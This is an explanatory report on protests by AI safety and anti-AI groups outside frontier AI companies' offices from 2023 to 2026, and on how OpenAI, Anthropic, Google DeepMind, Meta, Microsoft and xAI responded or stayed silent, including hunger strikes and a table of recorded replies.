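# How frontier AI companies responded to protests at their offices

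## Who protested, what they asked for, and what counts as a response

Since 2023, campaigners who believe that artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe have protested outside the offices of the companies that build it. Their main targets are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI, and Meta. The largest marches have been in San Francisco and London. Many protesters fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or surpass people at nearly every intellectual task, might escape human control and cause human extinction. Others came because of military contracts, lost jobs, or the water and electricity that data centres use.

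### The groups and their quarrel over the law

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI has since become a network of national organisations. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads from Berkeley, is a separate body, and the two have fallen out. The discussion under the LessWrong forum post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* centres on PauseAI's objection to attacks on the character of people in the industry.

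Stop AI came out of a split with PauseAI. In February 2024 Elmore organised a protest at OpenAI with Sam Kirchner, who represented a group called No AGI. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* noted at the time that PauseAI could accept AGI if someone found a safe way to build it, while No AGI opposed it outright. Later that year Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of civil disobedience over abortion rights, founded Stop AI. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. PauseAI (2024), in a note it added to its page about the joint protest in November 2025, denies that Kirchner was ever a member. But Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quotes PauseAI giving much the same reason for the split, that its leadership would not let the two men take illegal direct action. Stop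 AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

The disagreement is partly about whom a protest is for. PauseAI requires everyone at its protests to obey the law and cooperate with the police. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that a protest shows politicians how many voters care and how seriously, and that a group loses credibility with them if it looks like a band of rebels. Stop AI argues in its founding proposal that a small number of people could halt AGI by repeatedly barricading company entrances, and that a criminal record hardly matters if the alternative is extinction. It relies on research finding that peaceful movements usually succeed once 3.5% of a population takes part. As Stop AI acknowledges, that research is about overthrowing tyrannical governments, so it is a poor guide to what a few dozen people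 can get a company to do.

Both groups renounce violence, but Stop AI is no longer the only group whose protesters accept arrest. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reported that more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office in August 2026, and that police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The climate group Sunrise Movement organised the protest with QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to abandon ChatGPT. Most of the movement still avoids such tactics. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic action.

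Two other groups try to bring the rest together. Stop the AI Race, organised by former AI safety researcher Michaël Trazzi, asks company leaders for one narrow promise and invites anyone who supports it to join. Irreplaceable launched in August 2026 with founders from climate activism, civil rights organisations and national labour unions. It wants Congress to legislate. The groups' memberships overlap a good deal. Stop AI, PauseAI and QuitGPT supporters all joined a Stop the AI Race march in March 2026, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists both Stop the AI Race and the Sunrise Movement as partners. A company facing such a crowd therefore receives several demands at once, some of which are incompatible.

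### Tactics and turnout

The groups have relied on four tactics. In a picket, people stand at an entrance with signs but don't block it. In a march, they walk from one company's office to another's, so they can make the same demand of several rivals in one event. In a blockade, they physically obstruct an entrance, usually expecting to be arrested. At one Stop AI protest, members sat down in front of OpenAI's doors, and three people were arrested for trespassing, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. In a hunger strike, a protester refuses food outside the building, sometimes for weeks. Reichstadter spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic in 2025, taking vitamins and electrolytes, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

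The tactics put different kinds of pressure on a company. Staff can walk past a picket, but if protesters block the door, the company has to decide whether to wait, negotiate or call the police. A hunger strike obstructs nobody, but staying silent becomes more awkward for the company as the striker's health gets worse.

The crowds were small for the first two years. PauseAI described its June 2025 protest at Google DeepMind's London office as its biggest up to then. Numbers jumped in 2026. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people on a February march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* gives an organisers' figure of up to 500. Hunter's *Photos* (2026) reported that hundreds walked from OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July.

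Growth has been uneven, though. A QuitGPT protest at OpenAI in March drew about three dozen people. A September rally outside a San Francisco technology conference drew about two dozen (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Irreplaceable's October walkout reached 50 cities and college campuses, but KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported only about two dozen people at OpenAI. The big marches were on Saturdays and these smaller protests on weekdays, which probably explains some of the difference in turnout. The largest crowds therefore came when fewer employees were likely to be at work. The highest figure, around 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on November 21, 2026, deserves caution because it comes from a short item on a minor news site (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

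### What the protesters asked for

The demands range from ones a company could meet in an afternoon to ones that would put it out of business, so just counting how many were met or refused would be misleading.

The easiest demand to meet is to publish a safety report, a document that sets out how a company tested a model for dangerous behaviour. A company needs nobody's permission to write one, and outsiders can check whether it has appeared. PauseAI made this kind of demand at Google DeepMind in June 2025, when it accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026 and listed eight conditions, any one of which would end his fast. One of them, a warning on every Anthropic product under the heading "AI might kill everyone", would cost about as little as a safety report, at least in money. TechSpot's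 *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had already warned of that possibility in the prospectus for its share offering.

A company can also drop a military contract on its own, but doing so costs revenue and may anger a government. PauseAI and No AGI asked OpenAI to give up the Pentagon as a client in February 2024, after the company had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy. Two years later, QuitGPT protested over a new Pentagon deal. Later that week, the Pentagon showed the possible consequences of refusal when it formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two sides failed to agree on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company can also partly meet the protesters' demand by keeping the contract but narrowing what it permits.

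A conditional pause is a promise to stop developing more powerful models if all other major developers do the same. Stop The AI Race (2026) adds that the others must stop credibly and that independent auditors must check. The promise is easy to make because it binds nobody until every competitor, including Chinese companies, has agreed, but keeping it would be enormously expensive. Trazzi told Dazed in September 2025, during his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, that he wanted to ask for something the company's head, Demis Hassabis, "might actually do". The narrow demand also attracts people who would avoid a general protest against AI. Sloan (2026) says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would not have joined one, and praises the demand's "elegance". The condition that makes the promise easy to accept is also its weakness, because a leader who expects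 rivals never to stop can agree to it without expecting to pause.

The next demand is a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, train or refine their own successors. According to Futurism, Trazzi told reporters at the March 2026 march that this prospect was the reason for wanting a pause. A company could forbid the practice in its own laboratories, but it would have to decide where ordinary help with research ends and self-improvement begins. That line is already blurred, since Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher. A company that stopped alone would also fear falling behind. Callender's conditions reflect the difficulty, since he looked to California or the federal government to use executive powers on this point.

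The most extreme demand, which no company could meet and stay in business, comes from Stop AI. It wants governments to disband any company devoted solely to general-purpose AI and to destroy the existing models, starting with every neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly what the group says GPT-4 required.

Stop AI addresses that demand to governments, and other groups that protest at AI companies' offices also appeal to governments. PauseAI wants a pause based on a binding international treaty, which only governments can conclude. Stop the AI Race has since planned a march from OpenAI and Anthropic to San Francisco's City Hall, to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to enforce a pause locally. Organisers like these protest at the offices partly to reach an audience beyond the company, so a protest may still succeed if it gets nothing from the company.

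### Responses, concessions and causes

A response is anything a company or its staff did because protesters were outside, such as issuing a press statement, locking the lobby, calling the police or talking to protesters on the pavement. A decision to say nothing also counts. An arrest is a police action, so it is evidence about the company only if the company asked for it. Responses come within hours or days, and people at the scene can see many of them. A change in policy may follow weeks or months later, in a contract or a document that never mentions the protest. A company's response doesn't indicate whether its policy will change. It might call the police and rewrite its policy the next month, or send out a sympathetic employee to talk and then change nothing.

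Later changes also differ in how firmly they bind. A stated position is what an executive or company says it favours, without any obligation to act. One example is Hassabis's statement, reported by PauseAI in February 2026, that he would support a pause in principle. A commitment is a public promise to act in a specified way under specified conditions. Hassabis would have made one if he had promised that Google DeepMind would stop training larger models once named competitors stopped and auditors confirmed it. Trazzi makes the same distinction when he complains that chief executives who say what they "expect" have not committed to anything.

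In this report, a concession is a full or partial change in a company's conduct, written policy or contracts toward what protesters asked for. A commitment counts as a concession once the company writes it into policy. The term applies whether or not the company gave way under pressure, because the reason for a change is much harder to establish than its direction.

Stop the AI Race claimed that "Public pressure works" in its invitation to the March 2026 march. The group had asked Hassabis for a conditional pause in September 2025, and early the next year he said he would be open to one. That timing suggests the pressure influenced him, but the same invitation gives a reason for doubt. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying at Davos that he would agree to pause with Hassabis if coordination were possible, and the group was only then bringing its demand to Amodei. A hunger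 striker had already protested to Amodei, but with the much larger demand that he stop developing frontier AI altogether. If Amodei could come to support a conditional pause without a campaign asking him for one, Hassabis might have done so too.

Timing also makes it hard to tell whether a company is responding to a protest, because organisers protest when an issue is already drawing attention. QuitGPT gathered at OpenAI in March 2026 because the Pentagon deal had caused an uproar. Users were publicly cancelling their accounts, and any revision of the contract could have been a response to them. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) describes a protest at the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Investors and the press were already watching Anthropic that day. In September 2026 several pressures arose within days of one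 another, so a company that slowed down that autumn had many reasons to do so besides the protests. Irreplaceable's own collection of quotations from that month includes an Anthropic employee who had resigned in protest, an OpenAI researcher calling for a slowdown, two US senators, and Amodei writing that companies must slow the pace.

Trazzi sensibly chose a demand that Hassabis might accept, but that makes it even harder to judge whether the protest had an effect. The more willing a company already is to do something, the less we can learn about the protest from its agreement. Nobody can directly observe what the company would have done without the protest. Even a company that changed nothing afterward might otherwise have gone further in the direction the protesters feared.

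## What the companies said in public

Reporters who cover a protest usually ask the company for comment and report the result in a single sentence. "Declined to comment" means the company received the question and chose not to answer, while a company that "did not respond" may have missed the message or needed more time than the deadline allowed. Many stories contain no such sentence, so readers can't tell whether the reporter asked.

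### The first office protests, 2023

PauseAI began picketing company offices within weeks of its founding. The first protests on PauseAI's list are at Google DeepMind in London (May 19 to 22, 2023), OpenAI in San Francisco (May 20) and Microsoft in Brussels (May 23). Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, mentions the London and San Francisco pickets but gives no turnout for either. No public reply from Google DeepMind or OpenAI to the London and San Francisco pickets is known.

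Five members of PauseAI protested at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels against an AI event the company was hosting. One carried a placard reading "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable." In its notice for the protest, PauseAI (2023) explained that it chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and, as PauseAI saw it, was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful systems. The protesters wanted governments, and the European Union in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause AI development until society was prepared.

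Microsoft told Volpicelli in a statement that it was "optimistic" about AI and that everyone building, deploying or using the technology had "a collective obligation to do so responsibly". This did not address the demand. Microsoft could not have called a summit itself, but it could have said whether it would support one, or whether it thought a pause was a bad idea. The statement also gave Microsoft no particular responsibility, since the obligation it described extended even to users. It was general enough to answer almost any question about AI. Microsoft probably had similar wording ready, because it had many officials and journalists to talk to that week, when the heads of Google and OpenAI were both touring Europe and EU lawmakers were working on the AI Act.

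On September 29, 2023, Holly Elmore organised a protest at Meta's San Francisco office. PauseAI lists the protest as "not officially PauseAI". The complaint concerned model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and a company cannot take them back once it has published them. *Protestors to Meta AI* (insideHPC, 2023) reproduces the organisers' notice, in which they demanded that Meta stop publishing its weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation".

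beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, an excerpt from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, set the protesters' case against the view that only an open approach can make AI trustworthy. No reply from Meta to the picket has come to light, but its position was hardly a mystery. Elmore's own complaint was that Meta said it planned to go on releasing weights.

### OpenAI before the large marches

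For the next two years, most recorded protests took place at OpenAI. Jobs & Hire's *OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT* (2024) reported dozens of people outside the company's headquarters in February 2024, protesting mainly against its dealings with the military.

The picket of May 13, 2024 was smaller and had a different purpose. About a dozen people came on a Monday morning to ask for a pause in developing the next generation of models, KQED reported. They timed it for the week before the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting where industry leaders were to discuss the previous year's commitments on transparency and human oversight. OpenAI expected to attend. Several signs were aimed at the engineers going in to work, including one that read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience."

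OpenAI did not return KQED's request for comment. That morning it was presenting a new model in a livestream, with faster responses and the ability to read a person's mood from their face. The press office may have ignored the request or been too busy to answer, and KQED's sentence doesn't show which. OpenAI evidently saw no need to change its plans for a dozen protesters outside, though there was little reason to expect it to.

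OpenAI said just as little when protesters broke the law. It had not commented when KTVU reported on the February 2025 Stop AI sit-in. Police later arrested Guido Reichstadter at the company's headquarters for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away. According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, OpenAI and the lawyer for its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to comment. In November 2025 the company locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat and gave WIRED no statement before publication.

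### The marches of 2026

In 2026 a single protest began to reach several companies at once. PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the London march of February 28 together. *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026) put attendance at "a couple hundred", fewer than the organisers counted. The marchers' worries ranged from online slop and abusive images to killer robots and human extinction, so a press officer would have struggled to say what the marchers wanted.

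Stop the AI Race avoided that problem on March 21 by asking only for a conditional pause. Its marchers went from Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to OpenAI and xAI. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" outside Anthropic, while Futurism reported nearly 200. Some people may have arrived after Campbell counted, but neither report explains its figure. Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

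Neither report includes comment from any of the three companies. Much of Campbell's story instead consists of comments from Ahmed Banafa, a technology expert at San Jose State University, and Scott Wiener, a California state senator, on a plan for national AI legislation that the White House had just released. Futurism opened by saying that the protesters wanted "a complete stop to AI development", which leaves out the condition that made the demand modest. Someone who read only that article would take Anthropic's silence as a refusal of a far larger demand than the marchers had made.

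On July 11 the group marched again, from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In its invitation, Stop the AI Race (2026) had given the date as June 27 and said it would ask Altman, Amodei and Hassabis the question "AGAIN". The organisers evidently did not think they had received a proper answer after the first march.

Estimates of turnout at the July march are too vague to show whether it was larger than the one in March. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, reports "hundreds" at the whole event, though one photo caption describes "dozens" holding signs in front of OpenAI. Sloan, who marched, put the crowd in the "low hundreds". These figures can all be right, since a photograph shows only part of a crowd.

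None of the three companies is known to have replied to the July march. But Sloan quotes a recent post on Anthropic's website by the company's Anthropic Institute, which said that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same and systems existed for checking on everyone. Sloan found the post "encumbered by a few extra clauses" but close in spirit to the marchers' demand.

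### The Bellevue lobby and the October walkout

The student sit-in at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, D.C., on August 10, 2026, lasted two hours, Wilkins reported. Four days later, a national campaign against the expansion of AI protested at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle. *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) describes demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests entering the lobby with balloons and a chorus of "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI." An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, and a rogue agent is one that does things nobody authorised.

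The joke brought the protest national attention. Bishop's news site, GeekWire, asked OpenAI for comment, but no reply is publicly known. It isn't obvious what the company could usefully have said, since a serious statement about safety would have sounded absurd next to the balloons and a joking one might have suggested that OpenAI found rogue AI funny.

During the October 20 walkout, a small group outside OpenAI's San Francisco office carried signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", KQED reported. Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led the rally, and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke. Irreplaceable had 22 partner organisations for the national event, including a nurses' union and the Women's March, but the turnout at OpenAI was tiny compared with that coalition. The protesters wanted AI development to stop while the public and Congress set rules.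 Only Congress could grant all of that, but OpenAI could have commented, and no reply from the company is known.

### How often each company replied

The table lists these protests alongside others at the same companies' offices, including Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reported that Callender wanted the company to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. Snappr's *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* estimated that 50 to 75 people protested at OpenAI on March 3, 2026 over its Pentagon contract, while other coverage reported three dozen. Local News Matters (2026) quoted a defence of collaboration between government and AI laboratories, but it was an argument about the contract rather than a response to the protesters.

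"None found" means that no public reply has come to light. The company may have ignored reporters, or no reporter may have asked.

| Date | Office | Turnout | Demand | Public reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 19–22, 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | Not reported | Pause; AI treaty | None found | PauseAI |
| May 20, 2023 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Not reported | Pause; AI treaty | None found | PauseAI |
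| May 23, 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | 5 | Summit on AI risk; pause | Prepared statement | Volpicelli |
| Sept 29, 2023 | Meta, San Francisco | Not reported | Stop publishing model weights | None found | insideHPC |
| Feb 12, 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Dozens | Stop work towards AGI; no military work | None found | Jobs & Hire |
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About 12 | Pause next generation of models | Did not respond | KQED |
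| Feb 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Not reported; 3 arrests | Close the company; ban AGI | Had yet to comment | KTVU |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI's largest to that date | Keep safety commitments | Discussed below | PauseAI |
| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | Hunger strikers | Stop frontier AI; conditional pause | Discussed below | UnHerd; Dazed |
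| Nov 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | No crowd; alleged threat | None | No statement before publication | WIRED |
| Before Stop AI's trial | OpenAI, San Francisco | 1 arrest reported | Close the company; ban AGI | Declined to comment | KQED |
| Feb 28, 2026 | OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, London | 200 to 500 | Various, including a pause | None found | *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* |
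| March 3, 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | 36 to 75 | Drop the Pentagon deal | None found to the protesters | Local News Matters; Snappr |
| March 21, 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | "Dozens" to nearly 200 | Conditional pause | None found | Campbell; Futurism |
| July 11, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | "Low hundreds" to "hundreds" | Conditional pause | None found | Hunter; Sloan |
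| Aug 10, 2026 | OpenAI, Washington | More than 30; 13 arrests | General protest against AI | None found | Wilkins |
| Aug 14, 2026 | OpenAI, Bellevue | Not reported | Halt AI expansion | None found, though GeekWire asked | Bishop |
| Oct 20, 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About 24 | Freeze while Congress sets rules | None found | KQED |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 hunger striker, others joining for a day | End recursive self-improvement; lobby for a treaty | None found | Davis |

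The companies had 23 occasions to reply, excluding the two rows marked "discussed below" and counting a march once for each company it visited. Microsoft had one and replied. No reply is on record for the other 22, of which OpenAI had 13, Anthropic three, Google DeepMind three, Meta two and xAI one.

But news organisations reported only four of those 22 silences. All four were OpenAI's, and only the request in May 2024 concerned an ordinary lawful picket. Bellevue is probably a fifth. In the other companies' cases, no reply is on record, but that doesn't show that they refused to give one, so it would be wrong to rank the companies by how willing they were to talk.

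Larger protests were not visibly more likely to get a public response. The one prepared statement went to the smallest group in the table, while marches of several hundred people drew no known reply. That early statement and the later silences came from different companies, so they don't show that companies became less responsive as the crowds grew.

### Why a company might say nothing

Indifference is the simplest explanation. A few dozen people with signs don't stop anyone from working. At the March 2026 protest over the Pentagon contract, Platformer reported that presumed employees came and went "studiously avoiding eye contact". But according to Snappr, employees looked down at the same protest from a second-floor gym, so at least some of them were curious.

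A company may ignore protesters and still care a great deal about what the wider public thinks. In April, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the industry needed "to do a much better job" of explaining why AI would be good for people and their families (Fortune, 2026).

Lehane's remark fits a deliberate refusal to amplify critics better than it fits indifference. If OpenAI plans to talk about the benefits of AI, it has little reason to be quoted in a story about extinction. Responding to the demand for a conditional pause is especially risky. A chief executive who agrees makes news and may have to keep the promise, while a refusal gives the organisers a headline. If the company says nothing, the story fades within days.

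Legal advice is the most likely reason OpenAI stayed silent about the Stop AI cases. Defendants were awaiting trial for trespass at its premises, and Altman's side was resisting a subpoena to testify. Almost any company would decline to comment in that position. Legal advice is a much weaker explanation for silence about a peaceful march along a public street, where nobody at the company was about to be a witness.

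A company may also say nothing because its staff can't agree on a response. Some people at these companies share the protesters' fears, including the OpenAI researcher who called for a slowdown in September 2026. This is evidence of disagreement inside the companies, but it doesn't establish that the disagreement kept their press offices quiet.

Timing may also have limited the companies' responses. The big marches took place on Saturdays, when a press office may have only one person on call. A reporter filing the same evening might give that person an hour or two to respond.

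Press reports aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is correct, because a reporter would write "did not respond" in every case. The phrase means only that the reporter received no reply, whether or not anyone at the company read the question, drafted an answer or argued about it. Telling the explanations apart would require internal messages or testimony from the people involved, and even those might show different motives at different companies.

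A company can ignore the press while talking to protesters in private. In July 2026 Google employees rallied at the company's Mountain View campus to demand job security. KQED (2026) asked Google for comment and got no reply. The union leaders said that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not met them, but that they had had a productive conversation with a member of his staff. If KQED had contacted only Google, its readers would have concluded that the company had ignored the rally. The case is an imperfect guide to how companies treat outside protesters, because Google has reasons to talk to its own workers that don't apply to outsiders.

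### Which protests reach the news

The protests in the table are not a fair sample. PauseAI's list has 15 entries between May 2023 and February 2024, including several in London and one in Melbourne. Below the list, the group collected its press coverage, matching articles by name to only two of the 15: the Brussels picket, covered by Politico and Euronews, and the February 2024 protest at OpenAI, covered by Bloomberg and two technology sites. A few other articles were about the group in general. Reporters probably didn't ask any company about most of the other protests.

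The Brussels protest had only five people, so size can't explain why it made the news. Both protests were tied to other news, Brussels to Europe's debate over its AI law and the other to OpenAI's deletion of its ban on military uses. Later coverage also tended to go to protests that were unusual or large. The Bellevue protest drew national attention for its pink vests, though GeekWire's summary gives no headcount. Police hauling students out of a lobby made the news in August 2026, as did a February procession billed as the largest of its kind.

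This selection probably inflates OpenAI's share of the table. Campaigners do picket OpenAI more than its rivals, but its protests have also involved the chained doors, the arrests and the subpoena, which give editors a reason to send a reporter. A quiet lunchtime picket at Google DeepMind would leave little record beyond the organisers' own photographs, and if a press officer came down to talk to the protesters, that would go unreported too.

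## What hunger strikers and employees reported from the pavement

People who spend days outside an office can learn things that a reporter on deadline can't, such as which employees stop to talk, whether the guard will take a letter, and whether anyone tells them to leave. The fullest accounts come from September 2025, when three men fasted outside two AI companies, one man in San Francisco and two in London. But the men also had good reason to notice and repeat encouragement. Most of the employees in their accounts are unnamed, so it matters a good deal who vouches for each conversation.

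### Thirty days outside Anthropic

On September 1, 2025, Guido Reichstadter, then 45, set up a sign and a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, he had eaten chicken and pasta the night before, and then took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He had also fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

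Reichstadter said that on the first day he gave the security guard in the lobby a letter for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking for a meeting about the dangers of AI. It is unclear whether the letter got past the lobby.

Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard that he had three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. The first demand would have ended Anthropic's business, but Reichstadter seems to have been willing to settle for an explanation in person, which would have taken Amodei perhaps an hour. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Wilkins in an interview in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*.

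Reichstadter wanted Amodei to justify continuing to develop a technology that Amodei had already acknowledged was dangerous. Amodei had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The San Francisco Standard also wrote that Reichstadter, like the strikers in London, was asking for a halt if other companies paused too. That appears to be a mix-up, because his published statement called on Anthropic's management, directors and employees to stop "immediately", without any condition about rivals.

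Two weeks into the fast, Anthropic had not responded publicly. The following February, UnHerd reported that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had responded to the strikes. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. In the parting words UnHerd quotes, he spoke of a "malignant conspiracy" and accused governments of protecting it, but gave no medical reason for stopping.

Anthropic appears to have left him alone. He was on the pavement in front of the office when Wilkins interviewed him on the ninth day, and a reporter found him there again on September 12, surrounded by signs. Neither account describes guards or police trying to move him. Anthropic may have let him stay out of kindness, because it worried about how a removal would look, or because a company has little legal power over a man sitting quietly on a public pavement.

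Michaël Trazzi, who was about to begin his own fast in London, argued in a forum comment that Anthropic was a better place for a hunger strike than OpenAI, even though he considered Anthropic the more careful company. Stop AI had already chained people to OpenAI's doors, so he expected OpenAI to remove a striker sooner. Many of Anthropic's employees cared about safety, and he thought a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments among them, especially if security removed him. He believed these employees and Amazon had been the two main sources of pressure on Anthropic over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. He also thought Amodei would look inconsistent if the strike ended badly, because Amodei had spoken about the risks of AI more than his rivals had.

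Trazzi therefore thought Reichstadter was much more likely to meet Anthropic's leadership than OpenAI's. No meeting is on record. Nobody on the pavement could check Trazzi's other prediction, about arguments among the staff.

### The fasts in London

Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France, began his hunger strike on September 5 outside Google DeepMind's offices in Pancras Square. Reichstadter told Wilkins that he and Trazzi hadn't coordinated their protests, though Trazzi said he was there to support Reichstadter. Denys Sheremet arrived from Amsterdam on the third day. He had dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis, after deciding that the main problem was the race between companies, not a technical one. Reichstadter had set no limit on his fast, but Sheremet promised only to stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

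Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, found the two men sitting in camping chairs with a direct view into the lobby on Trazzi's fourth day of the strike. Trazzi was hungry, and climbing stairs tired him. Neither Waite nor The San Francisco Standard lists what the men in London were taking, although Reichstadter coached Sheremet on his regimen over a video call.

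Their demand was much narrower than Reichstadter's. In his first statement, Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. A few days later he put the demand in an open letter to Hassabis, specifying companies "in the West and China".

Trazzi complained to Waite that a lot of people had misunderstood this as a call to stop AI development tomorrow. His complaint was justified. The summary at the top of *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an essay based on a conversation with him, describes him as urging Hassabis to halt new model releases and doesn't mention other companies. An employee who read only the summary would have thought he wanted Google DeepMind to drop out of the AI race alone.

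The letter may have reached Hassabis. Trazzi wrote on X that a close colleague, whom he didn't name, had passed it on, and added, "We can assume he's now read it." Reichstadter couldn't say as much about the letter he left with a guard.

On September 11, his seventh day, Trazzi announced that he was ending his fast. He had fainted, and two doctors had advised him to stop. Hassabis had not answered him by then, halfway through the "couple of weeks" in which Trazzi had hoped for a reply. Sheremet was still fasting two days later, when he and Reichstadter discussed their experiences by video.

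### Who stopped to talk

Waite provides the best evidence of contact with staff because he witnessed some of it. He reported that several researchers from Google DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices had stopped to chat since the strike began, while many more people looked at the ground as they walked past. During the interview, a part-time researcher came out to ask what the protest was about. He said he thought the discussion was important and added, "I was just curious about people's opinions, and I listen." He didn't say he agreed with the demand. Waite doesn't give his name or employer.

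Trazzi described a warmer reception, writing on the forum during the strike that all kinds of people on the street were supporting him, including employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony. He also posted on X about conversations with two sympathetic Google DeepMind employees and with David Silver, who led the company's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Silver is the only senior figure who appears in these accounts of the London strike. A forum reader summarised Trazzi's post as saying that Silver too was "vaguely sympathetic", but this is a paraphrase of Trazzi's impression, with no direct quotation from Silver.

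The accounts from San Francisco contain even less. On the video call, Reichstadter told Sheremet the Bible story in which Abraham persuades God to spare Sodom if he can find ten righteous people there, and then said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic." He had been outside for nearly two weeks by then and apparently had not found ten.

Even if the strikers described every conversation accurately, the sympathy they reported is hard to interpret. Someone who stops beside a man who hasn't eaten for four days may just be worried about him. Employees who thought the protest was foolish had little reason to stop and say so, so the strikers were unlikely to hear from them. Trazzi also had friends at Google DeepMind, so some of the support he found there may have predated the protest.

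That last problem also affects his later claims. In January 2026 he released a 22-minute documentary about the strike. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) said that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". He went further in *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, a progress report to the film's funders, where he wrote that he had received many comments from his "DeepMind friends" after the film came out. He assumed that people inside the company had watched it and that this had pressured Hassabis into saying, a couple of weeks later, that he would pause if everyone else did.

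The messages are good evidence that his friends saw the film, but connecting that to Hassabis takes several more steps, which Trazzi acknowledged that he was assuming. He also suggested that the film may have led a journalist to put the question to Hassabis, in which case the staff would have played no part.

### Samin's objection and Trazzi's reply

Some of the sharpest criticism of the strikes came from people who shared the strikers' fears. Mikhail Samin, who also believes that AI could kill everyone, had talked to Reichstadter before the fast and was not convinced. In a forum comment that September, he argued that a hunger strike can be very powerful if the demand is just, the target will either give in or look like a villain for refusing, and the strikers have a wise strategy and a group of supporters. Samin thought these strikes fell short of that, and wrote that a small number of outsiders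 refusing food would not realistically get AI companies to grant such demands. He called the strikes "vibe-protesting", meaning that the men felt powerless and had chosen something that seemed to match the scale of the danger.

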